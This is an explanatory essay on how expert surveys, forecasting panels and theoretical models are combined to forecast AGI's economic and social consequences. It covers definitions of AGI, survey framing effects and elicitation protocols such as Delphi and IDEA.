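# Combining expert opinion and theory to forecast the consequences of AGI: methods and limits

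## What a forecast of AGI's consequences contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most kinds of cognitive work. Forecasts of its consequences address questions such as how fast economies would grow, who would still have a job, and whether people could keep control of AGI. Governments and companies want these forecasts because they must make many decisions about taxes, schooling, regulation and the pace of AI development before anyone can know what the consequences will be. There is no data on how AGI affects a country, so forecasters rely on expert judgements, which researchers gather in surveys and forecasting panels, and on theoretical frameworks, such as models of economic growth and arguments about loss of control.

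### Capability, use and effect

Take the claim that AGI will double economic growth. It looks like a single prediction about the economy, but it joins three. AI systems must become able to do the work (capability). Firms and governments must put them to work on a large scale (use). And that use must raise output by as much as the claim requires (effect), which for a country growing at 2% a year means 4%, every year, for as long as the claim runs. The probability of the whole chain is a product:

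P(capability) × P(use, given capability) × P(effect, given capability and use)

Some invented numbers show why it pays to keep the factors apart. Ana thinks AGI by 2035 is 60% likely, wide use 50% likely if AGI comes, and doubled growth 30% likely if use is wide. She arrives at 9%. Ben's figures are 90%, 20% and 50%, and he arrives at 9% too. They agree on the headline and on nothing else. Suppose it then turns out that firms adopt capable systems as fast as they can buy them, so that wide use becomes certain once AGI exists. Ana should move to 18% and Ben to 45%. (Growth could also double for reasons that have nothing to do with AGI, so these are probabilities for one route only.)

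Much of the disagreement about AGI is between people forecasting different links of this chain. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The time between links varies. American manufacturing took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across whole sectors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but user numbers are only weak evidence of its effects.

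Some consequences hardly depend on adoption, the middle link. Economic growth requires millions of users, but a model that can find and exploit software flaws is dangerous even when only the laboratory that trained it has access.

### What counts as AGI

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no generally accepted test exists.

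The meaning of "AGI" has varied. Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can do almost any work that would otherwise require human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. By some older meanings, AGI arrived years ago. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), George Musser quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who dates it to the first large language models. Musser also quotes Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, who thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

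The term "AGI" is too vague for anyone to forecast its consequences, so researchers who run surveys write more precise definitions. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used two in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) exists when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern feasibility, not adoption. The two sound similar, but the survey's median dates for them are almost seventy years apart.

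The Forecasting Research Institute set a different threshold for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. Under the definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each primarily non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

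OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition sets no limit on what the systems may cost, and "most" is open to argument. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares a system with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning, memory and perception, without any economic criterion. On its scale, GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%.

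The related term "transformative AI" usually means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This definition already includes the effect, so a forecast that transformative AI will transform the economy is true by definition.

In a hypothetical 2034, a company sells a system that beats nine in ten professionals at 95% of the tasks in every desk job, but running it costs four times as much as paying the human. No robot on the market can wire a house or turn a patient in bed.

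| Definition | Is this AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel | Yes | It clears the skill and task thresholds, and the cost is under five times |
| HLMI | No | Workers are cheaper, and many physical tasks remain |
| FAOL | No | Electricians and nurses remain, and desk workers are cheaper too |
| OpenAI charter | Arguable | It turns on whether desk work is "most" valuable work, and on how much supervision the system needs |
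| Match with a well-educated adult | Probably | Only cognitive ability counts; price is irrelevant |

If the system cost six times a salary to run, it would also fail the LEAP definition, even though its abilities would be the same. Price also affects the growth claim. If the system cost four times as much as a person, firms would buy it mainly where people are scarce or too slow, and growth might barely change, whereas at a tenth of the cost of a person they would buy it everywhere. The system would meet the LEAP definition at either price, so even a precise definition leaves much about the consequences uncertain.

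### What experts supply and what frameworks supply

In April and May 2026, LEAP's panellists forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 (of the century), agriculture at level 9 (of the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% probability to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

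Those figures draw on whatever the panellists know about chips, companies, laws, earlier technologies and how people behave at work, which is more than any model includes. But it is very hard to infer the reasoning behind them. A panellist who favours level 8 may expect brilliant machines and slow adoption, or middling machines that everyone uses. Written reasons help somewhat, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.7 million words of them, but they seldom show how much weight a panellist gave each reason. Respondents may also lack relevant expertise. Grace and colleagues note that theirs are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical factors that shape AI's course.

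A theoretical framework, by contrast, derives a consequence from stated assumptions, so a reader can check every step. As a simplified example for the growth claim, suppose AI takes over tasks that make up 20% of an economy's costs and does them for 25% less. Total costs fall by 0.20 × 0.25, or 5%, so the same resources yield about 5% more output. Over ten years, that adds half a percentage point to annual growth. To raise growth from 2% to 4% in the same decade, AI would have to take over something like 40% of the work at half the cost. Total costs would then fall by 20% and output would rise by 25%, adding a little over two percentage points to annual growth.

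The toy model's arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions may be wrong. It leaves out the possibilities that AI speeds up research, so that growth leads to more growth, and that the tasks people still do limit growth overall. An argument about loss of control has the same structure, but in words: if AI systems come to pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and if people cannot detect this or stop them, then people lose control. Someone who rejects a premise need not accept the conclusion, and the argument by itself gives no probability for any premise.

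It makes sense to combine expert opinion with theory. A toy model needs an estimate of the share of work that AI will take over, and experts can give one with a range around it. An expert who expects growth to double can use the model to work out what else that belief implies.

### Probability, conditions and calibration

Most of these forecasts are probabilities. "A 20% chance of AGI by 2030" is a *degree of belief* rather than a frequency like a die's one in six, because AGI will arrive once or not at all. A person who holds this belief should be as willing to bet on AGI by 2030 as on drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls in 100.

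A group's uncertainty comes from each member's own uncertainty and from disagreement between members. Murphy and colleagues found that each source accounted for roughly half of the total variation in expert forecasts in LEAP.

A *conditional forecast* is a forecast of one thing on the assumption that another happens: "if AGI exists by 2035, there is a 30% chance that growth doubles by 2045". Readers often lose the "if". In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050. It is tempting to report that experts put even odds on AGI by 2050, but the two answers together imply about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The experts also gave a 75% chance of arrival by 2065, under the same assumption, and a straight line between the two dates puts even odds overall at about 2057.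 (Medians from different people do not multiply exactly, so this is an approximation.)

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of fifty events an 80% chance, about forty should happen. A single hit or miss shows almost nothing about calibration, and no one has a track record on AGI's consequences from which to measure it. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

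*Deep uncertainty* means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. It is more severe than uncertainty about a coin toss, where the odds are known. Two economists may accept every published fact about AI and still disagree on whether the last tasks left to humans would hold back the rest of the economy, because the data to settle the question do not exist yet. They may also disagree about whether a rich country with few jobs would be a success.

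### What AI can do in late 2026

Forecasts in this field go out of date quickly, so one from 2022, 2023 or 2025 has to be read in light of what its makers had seen by then. As of December 2026, AI systems do some work that no human had managed, but they are still worse than an ordinary employee at other work.

The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours. Eleven months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead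 of IPO* (2026) describes an Anthropic demonstration in which Claude Fable 5.2 directed over 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days and produced an operating system that boots on a laptop.

The change since the older surveys is starkest in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By OpenAI's account, which the AGI Society relays, an internal model generated the proof and GPT-6 Astra then formalised and verified it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions in passing the November announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The announced proof was made with Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Both problems are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar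 prize. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave AI even odds of solving long-standing problems of this kind by 2050. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

AI is also speeding up its own development, though human researchers still direct the work. METR studied Anthropic's internal work for eleven weeks and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026).

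Results from ordinary office and research work are less dramatic. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular jobs of staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a person's. The top models scored 65%. The next month Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of capabilities, and none met the standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Models are weak at judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed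 for them useful.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), concludes from such workplace data that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do, and that the gap is widening. He has a point about AI's current level of ability, since benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark. But AI is still improving at longer tasks, as its success rate on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

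HLMI and FAOL, as defined above, have not arrived, and Epoch's results make it hard to argue that AGI in the LEAP sense has. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, judged that Fable 5.2 "almost" passes a looser test, which requires an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer.

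### The order of the work

Combining expert judgement with theory begins with questions that experts can answer. Researchers then choose the experts, collect their opinions and pool them into one forecast. Before they can use conditional forecasts to connect these opinions to theory, they have to identify the assumptions behind the economic models and the arguments about control and social change. They then score the forecasts that events have already settled, find a way to judge the rest, and decide how to act where the probabilities are unreliable.

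## Writing questions that experts can answer

In autumn 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. Of those who answered, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, and 71% did so for worsening economic inequality. But these ratings don't show whether the researchers thought worse inequality was likely, or unlikely but terrible, and they can't be checked against what happens by 2053.

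A forecast that people can check needs a precise question. The question should include an outcome that someone will measure, a date, and a rule for *resolution*, which sets in advance how to decide what the true answer was. If the answer depends on AI progress, the question also needs a condition about that progress.

### From "mass unemployment" to a question

The claim that AI will cause mass unemployment, for example, doesn't specify a country, a date or a number for "mass". "AI" could mean today's chatbots or AGI. No statistical office publishes the number of people out of work because of AI.

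The unemployment rate is the obvious measure, but it does not count people who have given up looking for work. It is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one, and people who stop looking leave the labour force. A hypothetical town has 100 adults aged 25 to 54, of whom 80 have jobs, 4 are looking for one and 16 are doing neither. AI then eliminates 20 of the jobs.

| | Before | All 20 keep looking | All 20 stop looking |
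|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.8% | 28.6% | 6.3% |
| Labour force participation | 84% | 84% | 64% |
| Share with a job | 80% | 60% | 60% |

The unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work, so a forecaster who correctly predicted mass job loss could still lose a bet on it. Labour force participation, the share of people who are working or looking for work, would fall as people stopped looking. It is the better measure for a distant date, because few people spend ten years looking for work that no longer exists. For a forecast of the next two years, the unemployment rate may be better. The share of people with a job makes a good second question because it falls whether or not those who lose their jobs keep looking, though it doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Limiting all three measures to people aged 25 to 54 removes most of the effect of longer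 schooling and an ageing population.

The word "cause" is harder to replace. One option is to ask experts to forecast the participation rate twice, once if AGI arrives by 2035 and once if it does not. The difference between the two forecasts is not purely the effect of AGI, since a world that builds AGI by then may also differ in other ways, but it is much closer to the original claim than a single forecast would be.

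Choosing a question's date involves a compromise between asking about distant outcomes and getting early feedback. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, point out that forecasters of far-off outcomes wait a long time to learn whether they were accurate, and that good short-run proxies for those outcomes are hard to find. Asking for forecasts for 2030 as well as 2040 gives at least one early check.

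A finished question might read:

> Suppose that an AI system meeting the LEAP definition of AGI is on sale by 31 December 2035. What will the average labour force participation rate of Americans aged 25 to 54 be in 2040, as first published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics? Give three values that you think the true rate has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of falling below. Then answer again, supposing that no such system is on sale by that date. In January 2036 the panel will decide by simple majority vote whether such a system is on sale. If the Bureau has changed its definitions by 2040, the organisers will use the published series closest to the 2026 definition. If there is none, they will cancel the question.

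The question includes the words "first publishes" because statisticians revise their figures. The answer wouldn't show whether low participation is bad. If AGI made the country rich and everyone received an income from it, people might want participation to fall to 60%.

### Tasks and occupations

Answers to even a careful question can depend heavily on its wording, which is called a *framing effect*. The best-known example in this field is the gap between forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of FAOL by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see why any occupation would take another 69 years to become automatable. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

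Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they offer several candidates, and their own data help to test some of them.

*Disruption.* Only respondents to the HLMI question were asked to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so respondents to the FAOL question may have allowed for wars or bans. But they put a 10% chance on FAOL by 2037, while a straight line between the survey's figures for HLMI (10% by 2027, 50% by 2047) gives about 30% for the same year. Disruption alone would explain the difference only if respondents thought there was about a two-thirds chance that something would halt AI progress within fourteen years.

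Respondents do not seem to have regarded manual work as the main obstacle to automation. When the survey asked for an occupation likely to be among the last to become automatable, the most common category of answer was "Computer and Mathematical" (91 responses), followed by the sciences (77). Respondents also expected AI to be able to wire a new house sooner (in 17 years) than it could prove publishable theorems (in 22 years). These answers count against the idea that people picture hands and tools when they read "occupation" and a computer when they read "task".

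Some respondents may have read FAOL as the date when machines actually replace everyone, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Even an adoption delay of four decades, as with electrification, would leave nearly thirty years of the gap unexplained.

An occupation might be more than the sum of its tasks because someone has to decide which task comes next, though that decision is arguably a task too. The FAOL definition is also easier to meet in one respect, since it only requires that machines *could be built* for each occupation.

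Before the FAOL question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that would be among the last. HLMI respondents got no such list. This looks like the strongest candidate explanation for the different dates, because someone who has just thought of the hardest case will probably base their date for full automation on it. The survey can't confirm this, but an experiment could, by giving one random group the FAOL question without the list and another the HLMI question with it.

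Several of these causes may work together. Until someone separates their effects, anyone who quotes 2047 as the experts' date for human-level AI should also quote 2116.

### Years, probabilities and named dangers

The survey also varied the format of its questions about dates. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. Answers in either format are points on a curve of probability over time, and a consistent person would give the same curve in both. The 50% point was 17 years away in the first group and 34 years away in the second.

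*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the 2016 survey, reports the same pattern in all its prediction questions and in its pilot studies. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, also split its respondents between the two formats. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues weighted them equally to produce the headline date of 2047.

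Changes in forecasts over time are more trustworthy than the forecast dates, provided the question wording stays the same. In 2022 the blended forecast put HLMI 37 years away. A year later, with the same wording, even the question format that produces later dates gave 34 years, so researchers had moved towards earlier dates. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that a 2019 follow-up by other researchers altered many questions, including the definition of HLMI, so that much of the follow-up's data is not directly comparable.

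Wording matters for questions about danger too. Grace and colleagues gave three random groups differently worded questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species."

| Stated cause | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

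Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. It may be higher because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people like round numbers and 10% is the next popular answer after 5%. The means are closer but also in the wrong order.

None of the three wordings separates extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts runs the survey, and its *FAQ* defending the methods concedes that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary, since some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part. He told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking about extinction at all promotes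 the idea that AI poses a threat of extinction. Comparing the three wordings can't test his objection, because all of them mention extinction.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

The largest known framing effect in this field comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 to estimate threats to humanity. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison with its experts. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the experts and those of the superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts.

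The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them the odds of some familiar events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and had them fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI. The AI estimate had been 2%, so it fell by a factor of 600,000. With eight billion people alive, that reduces the expected deaths from 160 million to about 270.

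The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director says his team then removed the least likely events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. They may have meant only that the risk was very small.

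The high answers are no more trustworthy than the low ones. Karger recalled that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, when asked on a New York Times podcast for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, said she had to be an optimist and gave about 15%. The institute's post *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes how people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight once someone asks about them.

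AI Impacts thinks this probably does not undermine the 5% from AI researchers. Someone whose real guess was one in a million would have little reason to type 5% rather than 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are good arguments against a rounding error, but they are weaker against the possibility that people use percentages as Khan seems to have done, as a scale of worry on which 5% is a polite way to say "unlikely". Repeating the experiment with experts and superforecasters would test this, but the institute had not done so when Karger spoke in 2024.

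Telling experts the probability of a reference event can also help. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she moved to 1 in 70,000. The true figure for stings is around 1 in 50,000. One good guess is weak evidence, but questions like this have known answers, so researchers can use them to test which formats help before asking about extinction.

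### The 23% that was not a probability

In its first survey wave, in summer 2025, LEAP gave its panellists three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid. In the rapid one, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of the scenario happening, although the panellists had not given a probability.

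Yarrow Bouchard spotted the problem in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* in November 2025. Bouchard compared it to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

To see how far apart the two quantities can be, let *p* be a panellist's own probability of rapid progress. Let *a* be the share of the panel that she expects to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and *b* the share if it is not. The average share she should expect is

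*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Carla thinks rapid progress is 20% likely and trusts the panel to recognise it, with *a* at 80% and *b* at 10%. Her answer is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%. Dev thinks rapid progress is only 5% likely but considers the panel prone to false alarms, with *a* at 43% and *b* at 23%. Elif thinks it is 50% likely but expects the panel to be reluctant to recognise it, with *a* at 45% and *b* at 3%. Dev and Elif also answer 24%, so a reader can't tell from that answer whether a forecaster thinks rapid progress is 5%, 20% or 50% likely.

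Even the best answer to the literal question depends on the scoring. Carla should give her average, 24%, if the organisers penalise the square of the error, but 10%, the share she thinks is by far the most likely, if they penalise the absolute size of the error. Probably few panellists worked through this in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster later admitted misreading the question. The 23% is therefore probably a mixture of predicted votes and personal probabilities, in unknown proportions.

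Bouchard could not at first persuade the institute that this was an error, and credits titotal, a pseudonymous forum writer, with doing so. By 2 December the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". The report still cannot give the panel's probability for "rapid", because the panel never gave one.

Bouchard had also objected to the scenarios. Even in the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots load dishwashers in some homes. Someone who expected progress to stall had no scenario that matched their view, and starting from such an ambitious scenario may have raised everyone's expectations. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers worlds slower than the slow scenario, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already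 arrived. The institute agreed that it should have included the words "best matching" when reporting the result.

The panel's vote was useful because no statistical office will announce whether AI progress was "rapid", and without a rule for resolving such questions the institute could neither score the forecasts nor reward accuracy. A vote works badly for plain facts, where a statistic or a public record is simpler, and it has drawbacks even for vague questions. The panel's membership can change before the vote, its standards may drift as people get used to better AI, and forecasters have to predict how their colleagues will vote as well as what will happen.

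Asking for the probability of a majority, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for AGI in spring 2026, avoids the worst confusion. If the scenario question used that format, Carla would answer 20%, which is her own probability of rapid progress. But Elif would answer 0%, because she expects only 45% of the panel to choose "rapid" even if the decade is rapid. Organisers can fix this by asking both for each expert's own probability of rapid progress and for the probability that most of the panel will choose "rapid". They can score only the second answer, but readers mostly want the first.

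### What careful design can repair

Pilot interviews are the easiest way to guard against misunderstood questions. Before its surveys, AI Impacts had test respondents answer the questions while saying aloud what they thought each one meant. Five such interviews might well have exposed the confusion over LEAP's vote shares. But interviews don't catch every misunderstanding. When Grace and colleagues asked how much AI progress the world would have lost with half the funding or half the researchers, far more people than they expected answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood. Interviews also can't measure how much a question's wording will shift the answers even when everyone understands it.

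Split samples can measure how much the answers depend on the version of a question. Researchers give each version to a random part of the sample, so any large difference must come from the question. Grace and colleagues tried two descriptions of AI safety research, one of which included work on bias and fairness, found no significant difference in how many people wanted more of it, and merged the results. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people answer the same questions twice, weeks or months apart, with the formats reversed the second time. This design can show whether individuals contradict themselves, not only whether groups differ.

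A comparison of two wordings is much less informative if different people answer each version. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard answered a version of Grace and colleagues' extinction question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the wording, because the audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, more than two years had passed, the answers were given as ranges, and the question had a new qualification about "unimpeded" progress.

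Asking a question in several wordings shows how much the answers vary, but not which one is right. Averaging them may not help either. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is about 1%, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 39,000. For small risks, it makes more sense to show respondents their own answer in another format and let them reconsider. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends presenting a number in several formats, such as "5%, or five out of every 100". It warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, because readers can take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500.

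Consistency checks find answers that can't all be true. The probability of extinction within 100 years can't exceed the probability of extinction ever, and extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general. If the same person answers both questions and gives, for example, 5% for AI in general and 10% for loss of control, the survey software can point out the contradiction at once and ask which answer to change. The check can't determine whether consistent answers are accurate, so it would accept 5% and 4% as well as 1 in 30 million and 1 in 40 million.

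## Choosing experts and gathering their judgements

No single profession can judge every step from what AI systems can do to how they change a country. AI researchers know most about capability, though half of those in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey had worked in their area for five years or less. Staff at AI companies often know the same things some months earlier because they work with unreleased models. Economists have studied how long firms took to adopt earlier technologies and how adoption affected wages. Policy staff follow what governments may fund, delay or ban. Superforecasters may start out knowing little about these subjects, but they have practice in checking how often similar events have happened and in expressing their judgements as probabilities. Members of the public know whether they would trust an AI doctor, and their expectations affect politics even when those expectations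 are wrong.

It makes sense to ask each group about its own link in the chain, although the groups have so far disagreed less than their training would suggest. Murphy and colleagues compared the computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy staff on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, and found small differences that were rarely statistically significant. Superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did, and the public expected much less. The median member of the public thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American work hours in 2030, compared with 18% for the median expert. Subject expertise hasn't clearly improved forecasts either. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well on the early questions from the 2022 tournament.

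A mixed panel is still worthwhile. Researchers could learn that the groups agree only by asking all of them, and the groups may disagree on questions about the more distant future.

Organisers can now also ask AI models. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered Grace and colleagues' extinction question. The models' 10% is twice the AI researchers' median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading models. In September, that median was a 12.3% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, while LEAP's experts had given 5% to a similar question. Models cost little to run and can answer many questions, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI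 Forecasting Agenda*, the best AI forecasters now match or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. But a test about a year earlier found AI much worse at conditional questions, and most questions about AGI's consequences are conditional. The 241 models' answers are also far from independent, since the models learned from much the same text.

### Ways of asking

A *mass survey* goes out once to everyone who meets some criterion, and each person answers alone. It is an inexpensive way to learn how opinion varies across a field. But respondents don't see each other's reasons, and someone who misreads a question never finds out.

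A *panel* puts questions to the same people repeatedly, so organisers can tell whether individuals have changed their minds or different people have answered. Keeping those people is difficult. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey of AI researchers. They heard back from 84 and could match usable answers for only 49. This group's forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. A fresh sample of researchers, given a definition that was somewhat easier to meet, gave 2060, almost the same as the whole 2016 group. With so few people, the panel's shift could easily be due to chance.

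In the *Delphi method*, experts answer anonymously in writing, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again, usually for two or three rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts, who rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to a famous colleague. The later rounds let them correct answers that differed only because they had understood a term differently.

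Participants in a *real-time Delphi* can see the running results and revise their answers whenever they like, instead of answering in rounds. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) laid the groundwork for a real-time Delphi on governing AGI. It used interviews, written replies and earlier public statements to gather the views of 55 experts on 22 open questions. Open questions can reveal outcomes that the organisers hadn't thought of, but they don't produce forecasts that can be pooled.

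Two other protocols, IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") and SHELF (the Sheffield Elicitation Framework), use a facilitator and a small group, often fewer than ten people. In both, experts answer alone and then talk. In IDEA, they then answer alone again, and the organisers average the results. In SHELF, the group has to agree on one probability distribution that a rational and impartial observer would hold after listening to the discussion. SHELF gives a decision-maker a single answer with an agreed explanation, but a talkative member can influence that answer more than in IDEA.

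### One question, step by step

The previous section arrived at a question about the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who will be working or looking for work in 2040 if AGI in the LEAP sense is on sale by the end of 2035. This example shows how four invented experts might answer it under IDEA: Farah, an economist; Goran, an AI researcher; Hana, a policy analyst; and Ines, a superforecaster.

**Investigate.** Each expert reads the same short briefing, with the definition of AGI and the past figures, and then works alone. The facilitator asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident the expert is that the true value lies between the two limits. The limits come first because people who start with a best guess tend to set their limits too close to it.

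Hana answers 75%, 84% and 81%, and is 60% confident in her range. Goran answers 30%, 80% and 55%, and is 90% confident. The facilitator can't compare these ranges directly, so she stretches or shrinks each one to a common level of confidence, here 80%:

new low = best − (best − low) × 80 / confidence

new high = best + (high − best) × 80 / confidence

Hana's range grows to 73–85% and Goran's shrinks to 33–77%. (This assumes that a range widens in proportion to confidence, which is crude, but the experts can correct the result.)

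**Discuss.** The facilitator shows all four answers without names and asks what could explain the low one. Goran says it is his, and that he expects robots to do most physical work by then. Hana points out that the definition covers only non-physical tasks, so it doesn't settle whether there will be such robots. Goran asks the others why they are so sure that people who lose desk jobs will find new work within five years. Farah admits she was thinking of earlier technologies, which spread over decades. The facilitator then asks everyone to name the most likely reason the truth would fall outside their own range. She doesn't try to bring them to agreement.

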